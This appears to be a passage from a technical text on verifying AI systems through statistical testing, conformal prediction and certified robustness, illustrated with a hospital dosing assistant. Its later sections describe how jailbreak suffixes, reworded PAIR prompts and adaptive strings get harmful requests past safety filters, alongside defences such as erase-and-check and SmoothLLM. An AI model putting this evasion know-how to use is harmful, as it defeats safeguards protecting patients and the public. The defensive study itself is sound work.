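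Sampling real use is the more practical option for the hospital. It could run a trial in which the assistant answers nurses' actual questions, sent through the same apps, while a pharmacist checks every answer before anyone acts on it. The test and deployment distributions are then the same, so δ = ε, and the first lower bound becomes (ε*L*/4)(1 − ε)ᵐ. With 2,995 tests, this is at most about 0.003% for any trigger, because a trigger common enough to matter is also likely to appear in the trial.

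Srivastava notes that when the test distribution is within a total variation distance τ of the distribution in use, the mismatch adds an error of at most τ*L*. With τ = 0.0005 and *L* = 1, the hospital could bound the failure rate in the tests at 0.05%, which takes 5,990 tests without a failure, and still guarantee 0.1% in use. It is hard to show that τ is this small. If a new type of question makes up 1 in 1,000 questions in use and never appears in the tests, the distance is already at least 0.001.

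A limit on ratios may be easier to defend. Suppose the hospital has good reason to believe that no set of questions is more than ten times as common in use as in the tests. This limit also covers the set of questions on which the assistant fails, so the failure rate in use is at most ten times the rate in the tests. To guarantee a failure rate of at most 0.1% in use, the hospital has to show a rate of at most 0.01% in the tests, which takes 29,956 tests without a failure. The limit would not hold in the app example, where the ratio was 100,000.

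Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, accepts that worst-case results don't make every restricted system hard to verify, but argues that they are the right standard for a general guarantee, which has to hold even in rare and difficult cases. That is true of a claim about all systems and all conditions of use, but the hospital's claim is narrower. The hospital can sample its nurses' questions, so it has good grounds for setting the worst case aside until those questions change. The operator of a public website doesn't, because an attacker who learns of a trigger can send it as often as they like, however rare it was in a sample of last month's questions.

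## Attaching an error rate to single answers with conformal prediction

Conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and others developed from the late 1990s, changes an assistant's answers to meet a chosen error rate, whereas a bound on the failure rate only describes the assistant as a whole. When the system is unsure, it returns several candidate answers, a shorter answer or none. The method works with any model but needs examples with known right answers.

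### Split conformal prediction

Suppose nurses often misspell or abbreviate drug names, so the assistant first must work out which of the 400 drugs in the dosing table a nurse means. The hospital lets it return a list of drugs for the nurse to choose from, provided the right one is on the list 95% of the time. The permitted share of misses is α, here 0.05. Split conformal prediction, the simplest version of the method, has five steps.

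1. Choose a score *s(x, y)* that is high when drug *y* is a poor match for question *x*. One minus the model's probability for *y* would do.
2. Collect *n* questions that played no part in training the model or choosing the score, and have a pharmacist name the right drug for each. These are the calibration examples.
3. Compute the score of the right drug in each example and sort the scores from lowest to highest.
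4. Take the ⌈(*n* + 1)(1 − α)⌉-th smallest score as the threshold, where the brackets mean rounding up.
5. For a new question, return every drug whose score is at or below the threshold.

With *n* = 999 and α = 0.05, the threshold is the 950th smallest score, because 1,000 × 0.95 = 950. If that score is 0.92, each list contains every drug that the model rates at least 8% likely. When the model gives 70% to one drug, 20% to another and less than 8% to each of the rest, the nurse sees two names.

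The guarantee requires the calibration examples and the new question to be exchangeable, which means that shuffling their order doesn't change their joint probability. Independent draws from one distribution meet this condition. The 1,000 scores of the right drugs are then exchangeable too, because one fixed formula produces them all. If no two scores are equal, the new one is equally likely to rank anywhere from 1st to 1,000th. It is at or below the threshold exactly when it ranks among the lowest 950, so

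Pr(the right drug is on the list) = 950/1,000 = 0.95.

In general the probability, called the coverage, is ⌈(*n* + 1)(1 − α)⌉/(*n* + 1), which is never below 1 − α. *Universal distribution of the empirical coverage in split conformal prediction* (2023) also derives this formula. Tied scores can raise the coverage but never lower it.

The proof doesn't depend on how good the model is, so even a useless model reaches 95%, but with very long lists. In *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024) consider the choice of score the most important decision in practice, because a poor score makes the lists too long to be informative.

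The 95% is an average over possible calibration sets as well as over questions. With 999 independent examples, the true coverage of any one threshold usually lies between about 93.5% and 96.5%. This variation matters more at the hospital's own limit of 0.1%, which requires at least 999 calibration examples. With fewer, every list has to include all 400 drugs. With exactly 999, the threshold is the highest score, and there is a 37% chance that its true miss rate is above 0.1%. Using the highest of 2,995 scores reduces that chance to 5%, by the same calculation as the zero-failure rule for testing.

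### Why 95% overall can mean 0% for some patients

Coverage is an average, like a failure rate, so it can be high even if the system always gets one group wrong. If 5% of the questions are about premature babies, the hospital could still meet its target even if every list for those questions lacked the right drug.

The 95% rate also doesn't apply to the lists that look most certain. If half of all lists contain a single drug, and every miss occurs on one of these, then 10% of the single-drug lists are wrong.

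A hospital would prefer 95% coverage for each individual patient, but Vovk (2012) and Jing Lei and Larry Wasserman (2014) proved that no useful method can guarantee this without further assumptions. Their theorem applies to inputs that never repeat exactly, such as precise measurements. If the answer is a number, any method that guarantees 95% coverage for each individual must return ranges of infinite average length for almost every input.

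The reason is similar to the argument about two assistants that differ only on a trigger. Suppose a patient weighs 20.0137 kg. For any one of the 400 drugs, we can imagine a second world in which that drug is the right answer for everyone within a tiny range around this weight. If the range is small enough, the calibration data almost certainly include nobody in it, so the data look the same in both worlds and the method returns the same list. That list must include the drug 95% of the time in the second world, so it must do so in the first world too. This holds for every drug, so the average list must contain at least 380 of the 400.

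The theorem doesn't strictly apply to text, because there are only finitely many questions of a given length. But long questions rarely recur word for word, so the calibration data contain little direct evidence about any one of them.

*The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) considers a weaker guarantee: 95% coverage for every group that makes up at least 10% of patients. Overall coverage of 99.5% is enough to achieve this, because a group of that size with a miss rate above 5% would alone push the overall miss rate above 0.5%. The paper proves that no method can do essentially better if it has to meet the guarantee for every possible group of that size, and lists with 99.5% coverage can be very long.

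### Known groups and known shifts

The hospital can get 95% coverage within a group if it names the group in advance and calibrates on it separately. For premature babies, it would set a threshold using only questions about them and apply that threshold only to them. This requires more labelled questions. At α = 0.05, every list for a group with fewer than 19 calibration examples contains all 400 drugs, and 20 groups with 999 examples each would need 19,980 labelled questions.

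Groups can also overlap, as premature babies and kidney patients do. *Conditional Factuality Controlled LLMs with Generalization Certificates via Conformal Sampling* (2026) builds on a method by Isaac Gibbs and colleagues for such cases. It starts from the fact that exact coverage for every individual is equivalent to

E[*f(X)* · (1{covered} − (1 − α))] = 0 for every weighting *f*,

where 1{covered} is 1 if the list contains the right answer and 0 if not. No useful method can satisfy this for every *f*, but one can choose a limited family. A constant *f* gives the ordinary average guarantee. An *f* that is 1 for premature babies and 0 for everyone else gives coverage for that group.

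*Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Improving Factuality of Generations by Large Language Models* (2026) compared a standard method with an adaptive one on two topics, inventions and landmarks. Both methods met their target on average, but only the adaptive one came close to it within each topic.

Weights also help when the mix of questions changes in a known way. Suppose 10% of calibration questions concern children, but 40% of questions in use will. If the lists cover 97% of adult questions and 77% of children's, average coverage is 95% in calibration but only 89% in use. To correct this, the hospital gives each children's example a weight of 4 (0.4/0.1) and each adult example a weight of 2/3 (0.6/0.9). The threshold becomes the lowest score for which the examples at or below it carry at least 95% of the total weight, which includes the new question's own weight.

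This restores the average guarantee if the weights are correct and each kind of question still has the same right answers. It can't help with kinds of questions missing from the calibration data, because there are no examples to weight. *Conformal prediction beyond exchangeability* (2022) covers the different case where the weights are fixed in advance. A hospital could use such weights to count last week's questions more heavily than last year's.

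If the hospital knows only how large the shift is, it can use the same bound as for failure rates. Coverage falls by at most the total variation distance between the calibration and deployment distributions. This bound can be very loose. In the example with children's questions, the distance is at least 0.3, so the bound guarantees at most 65% coverage, although the actual coverage is 89%.

### Sets of sampled answers

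Free text is harder than a choice among 400 drugs because nobody can score every possible answer. *Conformal Language Modeling* (Quach, Fisch and colleagues, 2023) builds the set by sampling answers from the model. The procedure discards an answer if its estimated quality is low or if it closely resembles an earlier one. Sampling stops when the confidence score for the set passes a threshold, or after 20 samples.

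The three thresholds, for quality, similarity and confidence, come from a method called Learn Then Test. For each combination of thresholds, it tests the hypothesis that too many sets lack an acceptable answer, using the binomial formula behind the Clopper–Pearson limit. It then corrects for the number of combinations tested. This guarantees, at a stated confidence level, here 95%, that the share of such sets is below the target.

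Quach and colleagues tested this on chest X-ray reports, news summaries and trivia questions. The miss rate, averaged over 100 trials, never exceeded the target. On the trivia questions, rules that used the model's token probabilities produced sets that were, on average across targets, less than half the size of those from a rule that only counted samples. In every task, a program checked whether an answer was acceptable. For example, an X-ray report counted as acceptable if another model assigned it the same 14 labels as the radiologist's report.

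If a model rarely produces an acceptable answer within 20 tries, no combination of thresholds passes and the procedure gives no guarantee. The guarantee also requires independent prompts, so it doesn't cover conversations in which each prompt depends on the one before.

Such a set would be of little use for choosing doses. If 350 mg is unsafe, the set "280 mg, 300 mg, 350 mg" still meets the guarantee because it contains a safe dose, but a nurse might choose 350 mg.

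### Removing unsupported claims

*Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees* (Mohri and Hashimoto, 2024) describes a method that returns a single answer with its least reliable parts removed. A language model splits the answer into separate claims. Each claim gets a confidence score, such as the number of times it appears in five other answers to the same question. The system then removes every claim that scores below a threshold and joins the rest back together.

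To set the threshold, a person checks the claims in each calibration answer against a reference. Each answer's score is the lowest cut-off at which all remaining claims are supported and stay so at every higher cut-off. The threshold is the ⌈(*n* + 1)(1 − α)⌉-th smallest score. By the same ranking argument as before, a new answer contains no unsupported claims after filtering at this threshold, with probability at least 1 − α.

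Suppose the dose assistant writes three claims: the limit is 15 mg per kilogram, the largest dose for this child is 300 mg, and the nurse should give it with food. If the first two claims each appear in five of the other answers, the third appears in one, and the threshold is three, the system deletes the advice about food.

Mohri and Hashimoto hand-labelled GPT-4's answers to 50 questions from each of three datasets. They split each dataset in half 1,000 times, calibrating on one half and testing on the other. The average result was close to the target, but with so few examples, results from individual splits had a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points. Rubin-Toles, Gambhir and colleagues (2025) reused the mathematics answers in *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality* to test a stricter requirement.

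| Method | Data | Answers with no unsupported claim | Claims removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mohri and Hashimoto | Biographies | From 25–30% to 80% (target 80%) | About half |
| Mohri and Hashimoto | Search-engine questions | From 78% to 93% | About a quarter |
| Mohri and Hashimoto | Competition mathematics | From about 75% to 90% | About 10% |
| Rubin-Toles and colleagues | Competition mathematics, stricter requirement | 90% | About 20% |
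| Rubin-Toles and colleagues | Competition mathematics, stricter requirement | 85% | Just over 10% |

The stricter requirement accounts for how steps in an argument depend on each other. If the system deletes "the child weighs 20 kg" but keeps "so the limit is 300 mg", the remaining claim may be true, but the reader can't see where it came from. Rubin-Toles and colleagues had GPT-4o draw a graph of which claims rely on which. Their method keeps a claim only if it also keeps everything the claim relies on, and it calibrates the threshold on these connected groups. The earlier method missed its target under this requirement. GPT-4o's graphs were less reliable for long answers.

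An output can be free of errors and still lack the final answer. At the 90% target, only 64% of the error-free outputs contained a correct one. An empty answer also counts as error-free. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) found in *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?* that high targets often left answers empty or uninformative, even when the model had reference documents. They recommend reporting how many answers are non-empty and whether the remaining text is enough to answer the question. They also found that small models trained to judge whether a text supports a claim scored claims at least as well as large language models, with less than a hundredth of the computation.

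Deleting a claim can also be dangerous. Suppose the assistant writes "the limit is 300 mg" and "halve this if the child has kidney failure". If only the warning falls below the threshold and is deleted, the remaining text has no unsupported claim, but it could lead to an overdose in a child with kidney failure.

### Controlling the average loss

Conformal risk control extends the method from right-or-wrong outcomes to any loss between 0 and 1, such as the share of unsupported sentences left in an answer. It needs a setting λ that makes the system more cautious, and the loss on each example must never rise as λ increases. *CARE* (2026), which applies the method to medical summaries, gives the rule. Choose the smallest λ for which

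(*L*₁(λ) + … + *L*ₙ(λ) + 1)/(*n* + 1) ≤ α,

where *L*ᵢ(λ) is the loss on calibration example *i*. The expected loss on a new example is then at most α. With *n* = 999 and α = 0.05, the calibration losses may add up to at most 49. If each loss is 0 or 1, that means 49 misses, which again puts the threshold at the 950th score.

*CARE* controls omissions as well as false statements, which addresses the missing warning. Its omission control has two settings instead of one, so it uses Learn Then Test. Conformal risk control bounds the expected loss, while Learn Then Test keeps it below the target at a stated confidence level (*When Does Learning to Stop Help?*, 2026).

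The dose assistant could use λ as the confidence it needs before it answers, and refer all other questions to a pharmacist. Raising λ never adds an unsafe answer, so risk control applies. With α = 0.001 and 999 calibration examples, the hospital would choose the lowest λ at which the assistant gives no unsafe answers on those examples.

This limits the share of questions that get an unsafe answer, whereas the hospital's requirement limits the share of the assistant's answers that are unsafe. If the assistant answers only 1 question in 10, a rate of 1 unsafe answer per 1,000 questions is 1 per 100 answers. *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (2026) aims to control the error rate among the answers given. The hospital could also fix λ using one set of questions and then apply the zero-failure rule to 2,995 answers that the assistant gives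 to new questions.

### Reasoning models and agents

Reasoning models may write a longer chain of thought than they need. *Conformal Thinking* (2026) uses risk control to decide when to stop them. It ends the reasoning when a signal such as the model's confidence is high, or when the problem looks too hard to solve within the computing limit. The user sets the permitted error rate, such as the share of early-stopped answers that are wrong. *When Does Learning to Stop Help?* compares several stopping rules and, of those that pass its risk test, deploys the one that uses the least computation. That total includes the tokens the model generates for provisional answers.

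Agents need a guarantee about the whole task, not only about each step. *Post-Hoc Trajectory-Risk Certification for Modular LLM-Based Security Agents* (2026) counts a task as covered only if the prediction set at every step contains the right answer. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) points out that better calibration of individual steps doesn't guarantee good calibration of the whole task, because mistakes at different steps can be related.

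*ToolChain-CRC* (2026) avoids this problem by treating each whole task as one calibration example. The steps within a task may depend on each other in any way, as long as the calibration tasks and the new task are exchangeable. The loss can include risks from searches and tool use that don't show up in the final answer, but it must not rise as the agent becomes more cautious. According to *Conformal Policy Control* (2026), many losses that matter in practice have no setting that meets this condition.

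### Whether coverage held under shift

In most of the 2026 experiments that changed the conditions after calibration, coverage fell below the target, sometimes by a lot. This can happen even when the questions stay the same. *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift* (Doula and Mühlhäuser, 2026) kept the models and questions fixed and changed temperature and quantization, two settings that operators often adjust. Temperature controls how evenly the model spreads its probabilities over possible tokens, and quantization stores the weights with less precision to save memory.

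One test ran eight small models on MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice questions, with a coverage target of 90%. Coverage averaged 90.2% when calibration and use had the same settings. When the settings differed, it averaged 63.9%, and in the worst case it was 50.8%. The effect varied between models and datasets, and some mismatches raised coverage.

Other changes in context have similar effects. In *Conformity Breaks Conformal Prediction*, Hu and Su (2026) found that coverage fell from 90% to 74% when a model saw other agents all give the same wrong answer. Chen and colleagues concluded that the guarantee for claim removal does not hold when the questions change or distracting material is added.

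In a more encouraging result, *C-GRPO* (2026) calibrated a 7-billion-parameter model on school mathematics problems, with a coverage target of 88%, and tested it on other subjects, including graduate-level science. Coverage stayed above the lower bound calculated from the total variation distance. This supports the bound, but the bound is below the target, so a system can satisfy it and still miss more often than its user intended.

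For a known list of possible settings, Doula and Mühlhäuser suggest calibrating under each one and using the highest threshold. Coverage then reaches the target under every setting on the list, but the sets are larger. If the hospital knows which settings it will use, it can recalibrate for those instead. Recalibrating the lists of drug names takes no new labels, because the right drug for each of the 999 questions stays the same and only the scores change. Recalibrating claim removal takes more work, because new settings can produce new answers, and a pharmacist would have to check their claims.

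## Certifying that small changes to the input do not change the answer

Conformal guarantees average over questions from one distribution, so they give no protection against someone who alters a particular question. Randomised smoothing gives some protection by certifying that a system returns the same answer for every input within a stated distance of a given one, and it needs only queries. The method suits images best, so suppose that nurses can also photograph a vial, and an image classifier *f* identifies the drug from the label.

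### Voting over noisy copies

*Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) gives the standard version of the method. The method turns *f* into a smoothed classifier *g*, which returns the answer that *f* gives most often to noisy copies of the photo. Pixel values run from 0 to 1, and the noise added to each value comes from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. The verifier certifies one photo in four steps.

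1. Run *f* on 100 noisy copies and note the most common answer, say drug A.
2. Run *f* on 100,000 new noisy copies and count how many get the answer A.
3. Calculate a lower confidence limit *p* for the probability of A, using the Clopper–Pearson method.
4. If *p* is above 1/2, return A and the certified radius *R* = σΦ⁻¹(*p*). Otherwise, abstain.

Here Φ(*z*) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below *z*, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. The radius is a Euclidean distance: square the change in each pixel value, add up the squares and take the square root. With σ = 0.5 and *p* = 0.99,

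*R* = 0.5 × Φ⁻¹(0.99) ≈ 0.5 × 2.326 ≈ 1.16.

### Where the radius comes from

Suppose an attacker changes the photo *x* by δ, which has length ‖δ‖. The noisy copies of *x* form a cloud of points around it, and the change moves the whole cloud by δ. The verifier knows only that *f* returns A on at least a share *p* of the original cloud. The guarantee must therefore hold for the worst classifier that fits this fact, the one that returns A on the smallest share of the moved cloud.

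1. The worst classifier answers A on the points that become relatively rarest when the cloud moves. With normal noise, this depends only on how far along the direction of δ a point lies, and the points furthest back become the rarest.
2. The worst classifier therefore answers A behind a flat boundary at right angles to δ, and gives another answer beyond it. For a share *p* of the original cloud to lie behind the boundary, it must be σΦ⁻¹(*p*) ahead of *x*.
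3. The centre of the moved cloud is ‖δ‖ closer to the boundary, so the share of that cloud behind it is Φ(Φ⁻¹(*p*) − ‖δ‖/σ).
4. This share is above 1/2, and A still wins the vote, whenever ‖δ‖ < σΦ⁻¹(*p*).

In the example, a change of length 1 leaves A with at least 63% of the votes, and a change of length 1.16 could bring A down to 50%. The formula also holds with more than two possible answers, because an answer with over half the votes always wins. Cohen and colleagues prove that no larger radius can be certified without further assumptions, because the worst classifier in the proof fits everything the verifier has observed.

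The number of samples also limits the radius. If all 100,000 copies get the same answer, the lower limit at 99.9% confidence is 0.001^(1/100,000) ≈ 0.99993, and Φ⁻¹ of that is about 3.8. The certified radius therefore cannot exceed about 3.8σ, even if *f* gives the same answer to every image. Certifying a radius of 5σ would take about 24 million copies.

### What the certificate covers and what it costs

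The certificate applies only to *g*. The original classifier *f* may still misread the photo after a tiny change, so the hospital has to deploy the vote. Certifying one image took Cohen and colleagues 110 seconds, but a vote over 100 noisy copies took only 0.15 seconds. With 100 copies, the vote was too close to call for 12% of images, compared with 1% with 10,000 copies. An attacker can also make the system abstain by pushing the vote close to a tie without leaving the certified radius.

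A certified answer can be wrong, so researchers report certified accuracy, the share of test images that the smoothed classifier labels correctly with a certified radius of at least the stated size. The table gives results on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. The figures in brackets are the same classifier's accuracy on unaltered images.

| Method | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1.0 | Radius 3.0 |
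|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen and colleagues, 2019 | 49% (67%) | 37% (57%) | 12% (44%) |
| Denoiser, classifier not retrained | 62% (73%) | 54% (73%) | 13% (59%) |
| Denoiser, classifier retrained, 2025 | 74% (79%) | 64% (79%) | 29% (68%) |

Ordinary classifiers do badly on noisy images, so Cohen and colleagues trained theirs on them. A verifier who can only send queries can't retrain the classifier, but can put a denoiser, a network that removes noise, in front of it. The last two rows come from *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues, 2025), which found that denoisers leave distortions the classifier wasn't trained on. The researchers retrained the classifier on the worst of these. They tested only 100 images, so the true rate behind the 74% could plausibly be anywhere from 64% to 82%.

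The noise lowers accuracy even on unaltered images. A related classifier scores 88.6% on ImageNet before smoothing, according to *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025). A hospital could send every photo that lacks a certificate at radius 0.5 to a pharmacist. With the best classifier in the table, the pharmacist would receive at most 26% of the test images.

### Changes to every pixel

An ImageNet photo usually has 224 × 224 pixels with three colour values each, or 150,528 numbers. Changing every number by *t* is a change of length *t*√150,528 ≈ 388*t*. The radius of 1.16 therefore allows every number to change by only 0.003, which is less than one of the 255 steps computers usually use to store brightness.

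Researchers often want to certify changes of up to 8 steps in every number, and such a change can have a length of 12.2. Since 100,000 samples limit the certified radius to 3.8σ, σ would have to be at least 3.2. That is more than three times the full range from black to white, so the noise would hide almost all of the photo.

Other kinds of noise don't avoid this problem. Blum, Dick and colleagues (2020) prove in *Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify ℓ∞ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images* that if noise certifies a fixed change per pixel for every possible classifier, its variance in at least 99% of the pixels must grow in proportion to the number of pixels. Dividing the ordinary radius by the square root of the number of pixel values, as in the example, is therefore close to the best that smoothing can do. *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness*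 (2020) reaches a similar conclusion for noise that is independent from pixel to pixel.

Higher resolution doesn't necessarily make a per-pixel certificate harder to obtain. Cohen and colleagues point out that a larger version of the same image can tolerate more noise, because averaging neighbouring pixels removes some of it. Doubling the number of pixels along each side doubles the σ that the image can tolerate, but it also doubles the σ that a per-pixel certificate requires. The two effects cancel out, so a certificate that can't be obtained at one resolution still can't be obtained at the higher one.

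### What a smoothness assumption buys

These limits apply to proofs that assume nothing about *f*. A verifier who has a bound on how quickly the system's output can change can prove more. One such bound is a Lipschitz constant, a number *L* such that the outputs for two inputs never differ by more than *L* times the distance between the inputs.

Suppose a dose calculator takes only the patient's weight. Its safety margin is the dosing table's limit minus the dose it recommends, and the hospital knows that this margin changes by at most 10 mg per kilogram. The hospital queries the calculator at 10.5 kg, 11.5 kg and so on up to 29.5 kg. Every weight from 10 to 30 kg is within 0.5 kg of one of these 20 queries, so the margin at that weight is at most 5 mg smaller than the margin at the query. If all 20 margins are at least 5 mg, the calculator never recommends a dose above the table's limit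 in that range.

This guarantee is certain and covers weights that nobody tested. Without the constant, the calculator could pass all 20 queries and still recommend an overdose at 17.3 kg.

But the number of queries grows exponentially with the number of inputs. If each input needs 20 values, five inputs need 3.2 million combinations and ten need about 10 trillion. Choosing queries more cleverly can't avoid this growth in the worst case, because the margin could drop below zero in any wide enough gap between queries. For a photo with 150,528 numbers, covering the whole range of possible images is infeasible.

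It is also unclear how the hospital would know the constant *L*. Queries can give a lower bound, since two nearby weights with very different margins prove that the output can change at least that fast. They can't give an upper bound, for the same reason that they can't rule out a trigger. A correct dosing rule may also jump, for example on a child's twelfth birthday, and then no such constant exists.

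One alternative is to build the limit into the network. *LipNeXt* (2026) does this for image classifiers with billions of parameters and certifies ImageNet images at radii of about 0.14 and 1. Checking the limit requires the weights, so someone who can only query the network has to trust the builder's figure.

The verifier can also supply the smoothness itself by adding noise. Let *p(x)* be the share of noisy copies of *x* that get the answer A. Cohen and colleagues mention a later result that Φ⁻¹(*p(x)*) has a Lipschitz constant of 1/σ for any classifier. A can lose its majority only when this quantity falls to zero, which takes a change of length at least σΦ⁻¹(*p(x)*), the same certified radius as before. Because the verifier chose σ, it knows the constant without seeing the weights and can certify the whole region around one photo without a grid of queries.

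### Filters that erase parts of a prompt

Numbers can't be meaningfully added to words, so certification methods for text inputs change or delete tokens instead. Suppose the hospital opens its assistant to the public and puts a filter in front of it to reject requests for dangerous doses. Attackers can often get a rejected request past such a filter by adding a nonsense string found by automated search.

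*Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023) proposed a defence called erase-and-check. To protect against up to 20 tokens added to the end of a prompt, it runs a filter on the whole prompt, then on the prompt with the last token removed, the last two removed, and so on up to 20. It rejects the prompt if the filter flags any of these 21 versions.

If an attacker adds seven tokens to a harmful request, erasing those seven tokens recovers the original request. So if the filter rejects the original, the procedure also rejects the altered version. This guarantee holds for any filter that always gives the same verdict on the same text, and for any added tokens, including those from future attacks.

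The certified detection rate is therefore at least the filter's detection rate on ordinary harmful requests, which is easy to measure. The language model Llama 2, used as the filter, detected 92% of 520 harmful requests. DistilBERT, a small classifier trained for the task, detected all 120 in its test set. By the zero-failure rule, its detection rate on requests from the same distribution is at least 97.5%, with 95% confidence.

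The extra checks give the filter more chances to reject a harmless prompt by mistake. With up to 20 erased tokens, the procedure still passed 97% of safe prompts with Llama 2 and 98% with DistilBERT.

The number of checks depends on where the attacker may put the tokens. A block of up to 20 tokens could be anywhere in a 100-token prompt, so the procedure needs nearly 2,000 checks. If the added tokens can be scattered, it has to try every combination, which takes about 167,000 checks for three tokens and 1.3 billion for six. Using DistilBERT on their own prompts, Kumar and colleagues measured 0.3 seconds per prompt for two scattered tokens and 28 seconds for six. They also found that checking only a random 30% of the shortened versions caught over 90% of one type of attack, but this removes the guarantee.

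The proof requires the altered request to contain the original intact. If the attacker rewords the original, erasing tokens doesn't recover it, and the only protection is the filter's ordinary accuracy on the new wording.

### SmoothLLM and its two assumptions

SmoothLLM, which Alexander Robey and colleagues proposed in 2023, applies smoothing to the language model itself. It makes several copies of the prompt, randomly changes some of the characters in each, and runs the model on all of them. If most of the answers are harmless, it returns one of those.

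Its original certificate assumes that the attack string is "*k*-unstable", meaning that the attack always fails once *k* or more of the string's characters have changed. Whether this holds depends on how a particular model reacts to a particular string, so the certificate isn't model-agnostic. The assumption also appears to be false. Kumarappan and Mehrotra (2025), in *Towards Realistic Guarantees*, tested it on two 7-billion-parameter models, Llama 2 and Vicuna, and found that the attack success rate falls gradually as more characters are changed and levels out above zero.

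They replace it with a weaker assumption, that once at least *k* characters of the string have changed, the attack succeeds with probability at most ε. The old assumption is the case ε = 0. If *X* is the number of changed characters in the attack string, one altered copy defeats the attack with probability at least

α = (1 − ε) · Pr(*X* ≥ *k*),

and the binomial formula then gives the probability that at least half of the copies defeat it.

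To estimate *k* and ε, they changed different numbers of characters in attack strings, recorded how often the attacks still worked and fitted a curve. For Llama 2 and one automated attack, the success rate after *k* random changes was about

0.292e^(−0.376*k*) + 0.013.

This falls below 5% at *k* = 6. In their example, the prompt has 240 characters, 100 of them in the attack string, and SmoothLLM changes 24 characters at random. The probability that at least six of them are in the attack string is 97.8%, so α is 0.95 × 0.978 ≈ 0.929. The defence would succeed at least 98.6% of the time with three copies and more than 99.99% with ten.

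However, the curve is an average over many attack strings, and the formula needs an ε that holds for the string in use. Suppose 5% of strings still work after any six changes and the rest always fail. The average attack success rate is still 5%, but extra copies don't help against the strings that still work, so the defence succeeds at most 95% of the time however many copies it uses.

A new attack may not follow the fitted curve. Kumarappan and Mehrotra found that the curve fits one attack badly: PAIR, which uses a language model to reword the request persuasively. Changing a few letters barely alters the meaning of a sentence, so PAIR's success rate fell more slowly and levelled out higher. They recommend fitting a new curve for every combination of model and attack. They also assume that the attacker doesn't adapt to the defence, but a real attacker could search for strings that still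 work after random changes. The certificate is best read as a summary of how well the defence works against known attacks.

### Certificates for text that assume nothing about the attack

A vote can also give a guarantee for text without any assumption about the attack. Suppose a filter classifies many copies of a prompt, each containing a random selection of its words, and the majority verdict is used. Let ρ be the probability that a copy contains none of the *r* words an attacker changes. Such copies get the same verdict as before, so the attack can switch at most a share 1 − ρ of the votes. It cannot change the majority verdict if that verdict's original lead, as a share of the votes, was more than 2(1 − ρ).

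*Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (Cheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) derives this condition in its proof but states a theorem that requires a lead of only 1 − 2ρ. A simple counterexample shows that the theorem is false. Suppose each copy keeps 70% of the words, and the filter rejects a harmful request unless it sees one particular trigger word. Without that word, every copy is rejected, so the lead is 100%. If an attacker then replaces one word with the trigger, it appears in 70% of the copies and the request passes. Since ρ is 0.3 here, the theorem requires a lead of only 40% and would certify this filter, while the correct condition requires an impossible 140% and would not.

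With the correct condition, copies that keep 10% of the words can certify that changing up to six words in a long prompt does not change the answer. But the filter then has to detect a harmful request from only a tenth of the request's words.

Other methods replace tokens at random and look for the worst filter that fits the observed votes, as the proof for images does. *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* (2025) shows that this is a version of the knapsack problem, which is to choose the most valuable set of items that fits in a bag of limited size. The worst filter gives a fixed number of "unsafe" verdicts, all on the noisy texts that the attack makes least likely.

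Delattre, Wu and colleagues (2026) combine this with noise on images in *Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing*. They certified LLaVA-Guard, a safety filter for text-image pairs, on pairs that are harmful only in combination, such as a hateful meme. Separate certificates for the text and the image wouldn't be enough, because an attacker can combine a text change and an image change that are each harmless alone. Among 100 pairs that at least one of their methods could certify, the combined certificate covered three appended tokens on average. With one appended token, it also covered image changes up to a radius of 3.76. Each pair took 10,000 runs of the filter and about 500 seconds on a high-end chip.

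That image radius isn't comparable with the ones for ImageNet, because the filter flags a pair if more than 4.6 in 100,000 noisy copies look unsafe, rather than using a majority vote. For a threshold τ, the radius for image changes alone is σ(Φ⁻¹(*p*) − Φ⁻¹(τ)). Lowering τ from 1/2 to 0.000046 adds 3.9σ to every radius, so a pair that looks unsafe in half of its copies gets a radius of 3.9σ instead of zero. But a harmless pair also gets blocked if as few as 1 in 20,000 of its noisy copies look unsafe.

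Unlike a filter with two verdicts, an assistant can word the same answer in many ways, so a vote needs a rule for which answers count as the same. In *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models*, Seferis, Wu and colleagues (2025) use a classifier to group answers, and their guarantee requires a bound on how often the classifier makes mistakes. They also calculate that 100 to 1,000 times fewer samples can be enough with little loss. For the dose assistant, a program could treat two answers as the same if they recommend the same dose.

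### Certified changes and real ones

Ordinary users change images by much more than the certified amounts. Brightening a photo by 10 of the 255 steps is barely noticeable, but the change has length 15, five times the largest radius in the ImageNet table. Taking the photo from a slightly different angle can change it even more. Smoothing protects against an attacker who makes tiny, carefully chosen changes to a digital image, and a nurse photographing a vial is unlikely to face that threat.

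Certificates for text come closer to covering some real attacks. The automated attacks that Kumar and colleagues describe add about 20 tokens, which erase-and-check can cover when the tokens are added at the end of the prompt. The certificate from Delattre and colleagues covers about three added tokens and is almost worthless at five or more. If the attacker replaces tokens instead of adding them, it covers an average of 0.33, compared with 1.02 for their text-only version. They explain that changing one or two words is often enough to turn an unsafe prompt into a safe one. None of these certificates covers an attacker who rewrites the whole request.

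Nurses' simple spelling mistakes in drug names are few enough to test them all, without adding noise. A ten-letter drug name has about 550 misspellings with one letter wrong, missing or extra, or two adjacent letters swapped. Testing 400 such names in one wording of the dose question takes about 220,000 queries. If the assistant always gives the same reply to the same text, these queries show with certainty whether any of the mistakes leads to an unsafe dose, but only for that wording and the patient weight in it.

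## Bounding the chance of a bad response from token probabilities

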